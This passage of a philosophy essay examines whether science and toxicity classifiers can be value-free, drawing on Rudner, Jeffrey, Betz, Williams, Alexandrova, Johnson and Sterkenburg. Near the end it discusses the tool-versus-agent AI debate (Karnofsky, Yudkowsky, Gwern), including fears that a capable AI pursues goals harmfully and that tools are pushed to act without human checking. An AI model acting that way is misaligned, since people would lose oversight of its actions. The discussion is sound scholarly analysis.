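Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that his view faced "great difficulties". One is that physics textbooks state laws without giving their probabilities.

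*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) offers a more flexible version of Jeffrey's reply. Scientists who are unsure of a probability can give a range, say only that an outcome is possible, or state what follows from a particular assumption. If they keep weakening a claim, they eventually reach one that is as certain, for practical purposes, as the fact that coal burns. Betz's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Under its guidance, authors should match the form of each finding to how much they know. They might give a full probability distribution for a well-understood quantity, but only the direction of change for one that is less well understood. Betz wants this because he thinks elected institutions, rather than a handful of experts, should decide which risks to accept.

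Other philosophers doubt that advisers can avoid value judgments so easily. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which these scientists have to communicate their results.

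Betz's approach could still improve toxicity scores. A classifier might report that annotators were split six to four, or that its training data included too few comments in a dialect to support a score. But the site still has to decide what to do with the comment. Jeffrey notes that a skater who is unsure of the ice cannot arrange to fall only partly in. A site does have intermediate options, such as putting a doubtful comment behind a warning or asking the commenter to reconsider it, but each needs its own threshold.

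Jeffrey's reply has a more basic problem when the hypothesis is that a comment is toxic. The doctor and the vet disagree about how much risk to take, but they mean the same thing by "active virus". The children's site and the comedians may disagree about what "toxic" means as well as how serious each mistake is. Suppose one comedian calls another a "talentless fraud". There might be a 90% chance that most strangers would call this rude, a 5% chance that the other comedian would, and a 20% chance that it would make somebody leave the discussion. All three could be accurate. A developer who publishes one of them as the probability that the comment is toxic has decided whose reaction counts, and the comedians can't undo that decision by raising their threshold.

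### Thick concepts and mixed claims

The word "toxic" expresses what Bernard Williams called a thick concept in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His examples include treachery, brutality and courage. He points out that applying such a concept usually gives people a reason to act. Moderators who judge a comment toxic, for instance, have a reason to remove it.

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Anna Alexandrova calls a claim "mixed" if it is an empirical generalisation about something, such as well-being, health or freedom, whose definition relies on a normative standard. For example, a finding that exercise increases well-being depends on data, but also on a judgment about whether well-being consists of pleasure, satisfaction or something else. "Toxic comments are more common under political articles" is also a mixed claim, because researchers have to decide which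 comments are toxic before they can test it by counting them.

In LSE's *Value-Added Science*, Alexandrova writes that inductive risk did not fit her case. The threshold formula shows how inductive risk differs from the value judgment in defining a label. If a classifier labelled every comment correctly and with certainty, each probability would be 0 or 1, and any threshold in between would give the same result. There would be no errors to weigh, but somebody would still have had to decide what "toxic" means. Betz acknowledges that his defence of value-free science does not answer the objection from thick concepts.

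Alexandrova opposes eliminating mixed claims from science and wants principles for using them legitimately. C4's word list supports her view. Replacing "toxic" with "contains a word from this list" makes the test plainly factual, but C4's list removed harmless pages about gay people and let through any abuse that used none of the listed words. People who want to reduce abuse on a site need some idea of what abuse is, and they do better to state that standard openly than to leave it implicit in a list.

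### Johnson and Sterkenburg on learning algorithms

Johnson cites a 2018 survey in which 40% of respondents thought that computer programs could make decisions without human bias. She accepts that data reflect social patterns and that engineers are under commercial pressure. She concludes that even a superhuman engineer, immune to such pressure, could not build a value-free algorithm for decisions about people.

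Part of Johnson's argument is Rudner's. A program that recognises human shapes could be acceptable at 70% accuracy if it only switches on office lights, but not if a self-driving car relies on it to avoid hitting pedestrians. She also considers Jeffrey's reply, and grants for the sake of argument that calculating a probability might be value-free. But most programs in use go on to classify people or things, and often to automate a decision. Even when a human makes the final decision, a score can influence it, and Johnson cites evidence that risk scores sway judges.

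The other part of Johnson's argument starts from the fact that any set of examples fits many rules. If every toxic comment in a small dataset contains both an insult and an exclamation mark, the data cannot show which of the two matters. A learning algorithm therefore needs assumptions that go beyond its data. Johnson argues that nobody can cleanly separate scientific reasons for such assumptions from social ones. For example, researchers tested a sleeping drug on the simple assumption that men's bodies could stand for everyone's, and many women took doses that were too high for them.

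Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, finds this part of the argument hasty. An engineer may adopt an assumption because it is probably true of the subject. A program that reads handwritten postcodes can assume, without appeal to any social value, that a 7 moved slightly to the left is still a 7. There are also mathematical reasons for some general methods, such as choosing the rule from a limited set that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Sterkenburg still agrees with Johnson that engineers inevitably make some choices for other reasons, such as ease of computation or mathematical convenience, and that they have to decide which examples are representative enough. The digits in one early postcode dataset, for instance, came from mail passing through Buffalo, New York.

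The term "value-laden" covers different kinds of judgment in this debate. Choosing a formula because it is easy to compute is a value judgment in the philosophers' broad sense, but not the kind people object to in ImageNet's "loser" category. If annotators relabelled a toxicity dataset by which comments were funny, the same learning procedure could be trained to predict humour. The procedure is therefore fairly neutral about what counts as toxic, while the classifier it produces reflects the labels. Johnson's conclusion is right for classifiers that sort people or their speech by contested standards and are used to make decisions. For a program that reads postcodes, it holds only in a weak sense that should worry few people.

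### A classifier as a report of opinion

A defender of neutral classifiers can accept nearly all of this and still object that a toxicity classifier only predicts what certain annotators would say. Whether most of them would call a comment toxic is a factual question, and the prediction can be wrong. A pollster can report that 60% of voters support the death penalty without supporting it. Similarly, accurately predicting the answers of racist annotators does not require endorsing those answers.

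Williams's account of thick concepts supports this objection. He describes an observer who studies a community and, with enough insight, can learn to predict when its members will use one of their evaluative words, even though the observer never adopts the word. A classifier might do the same for "toxic", and it would have no values of its own to set aside. The objection also fits Betz's advice to state the assumption on which a claim depends. Someone can say "By these annotators' standard, this comment is toxic" without judging whether the standard is a good one.

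The objection is right about what a score describes. A historian could use a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments to study what its annotators considered an attack, and Wulczyn and colleagues used theirs to estimate how common attacks were. Such reports need the same details as a poll, including who answered, when, and what the question was. "About 70% of these crowdworkers would answer yes to this question" is a neutral report, but "toxicity: 0.7" alone is not, because it presents the annotators' opinion as a property of the comment.

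The objection fails once a site uses the score to hide comments. A comment should not necessarily be hidden just because annotators would call it toxic. The site must also assume that comments these annotators would call toxic should not appear, and it adopts that assumption in practice when it connects the score to the "hide" function. Similarly, a government that automatically enacted the result of every poll could not call its laws a neutral report of public opinion. The annotators themselves might not have wanted the comment hidden, since people may judge a case differently when they know they are deciding whether it breaks a rule, as Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments with invented rules showed.

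Even without a threshold, the annotators' opinions can determine whose comments readers see. If a site leaves every comment up but shows those with the lowest scores first, readers will see few of the comments near the bottom.

Betz questions whether such choices always express values. If a scientist settles an uncertain question by rolling a die, it is hard to say which moral view the scientist has adopted. Similarly, if a site keeps a default threshold because nobody thought to change it, it may be wrong to say that its managers believe a false positive is four times worse than a miss. But Douglas's argument applies whatever the managers believe. Their choice has foreseeable effects on other people, so they are responsible for considering those effects and are not excused by having failed to do so.

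### Tools without goals

Others call a program neutral because it has no goals. Researchers at the Singularity Institute feared that a very capable AI would pursue its goals in ways that harmed people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the related suggestion of building AI as a "tool" instead of an "agent". Both work out which action would best achieve an aim, but an agent then carries it out, while a tool only shows it to a person. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car.

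A toxicity classifier is even more passive than Google Maps, since it only turns a text into a number and does not plan anything. If a commenter rewrites a hidden comment and gets it past the filter, the classifier does not try another way to block it. In this sense it has no goals, but it still applies a standard that people chose when they defined toxicity and labelled the examples. Google Maps also applies a standard when it puts the fastest route first, since a cyclist might prefer the safest one.

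Having a goal is therefore separate from applying a contested standard. A chess program chooses its moves in order to win, but it applies no contested standard to people. The classifier behind ImageNet Roulette had no goal, but its "loser" label could still insult people who uploaded their photographs. Karnofsky was concerned with the dangers of a program that acts on its own, and did not intend his proposal to show that a tool's output would be free of value judgments.

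In a reply to Karnofsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued that Google Maps is an easy case because its programmers know that drivers want short journeys. A tool that planned something more complicated would have to select which of a plan's countless consequences to show people, so it would need some measure of what they care about. A moderation tool has a similar problem on a small scale. If it shows a moderator 50 of the day's 10,000 comments, the moderator makes the final decision about those 50, but the classifier's standard determines which 9,950 the moderator never sees.

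In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that AI tools are unlikely to remain mere tools, because letting software act directly gets faster and cheaper results than checking each suggestion. Sites that receive more comments than their moderators can read have the same incentive to let a classifier's score hide comments automatically. The classifier would still only produce a number, but no moderator would read "I saw his ass yesterday" and notice that the annotators had misunderstood it.
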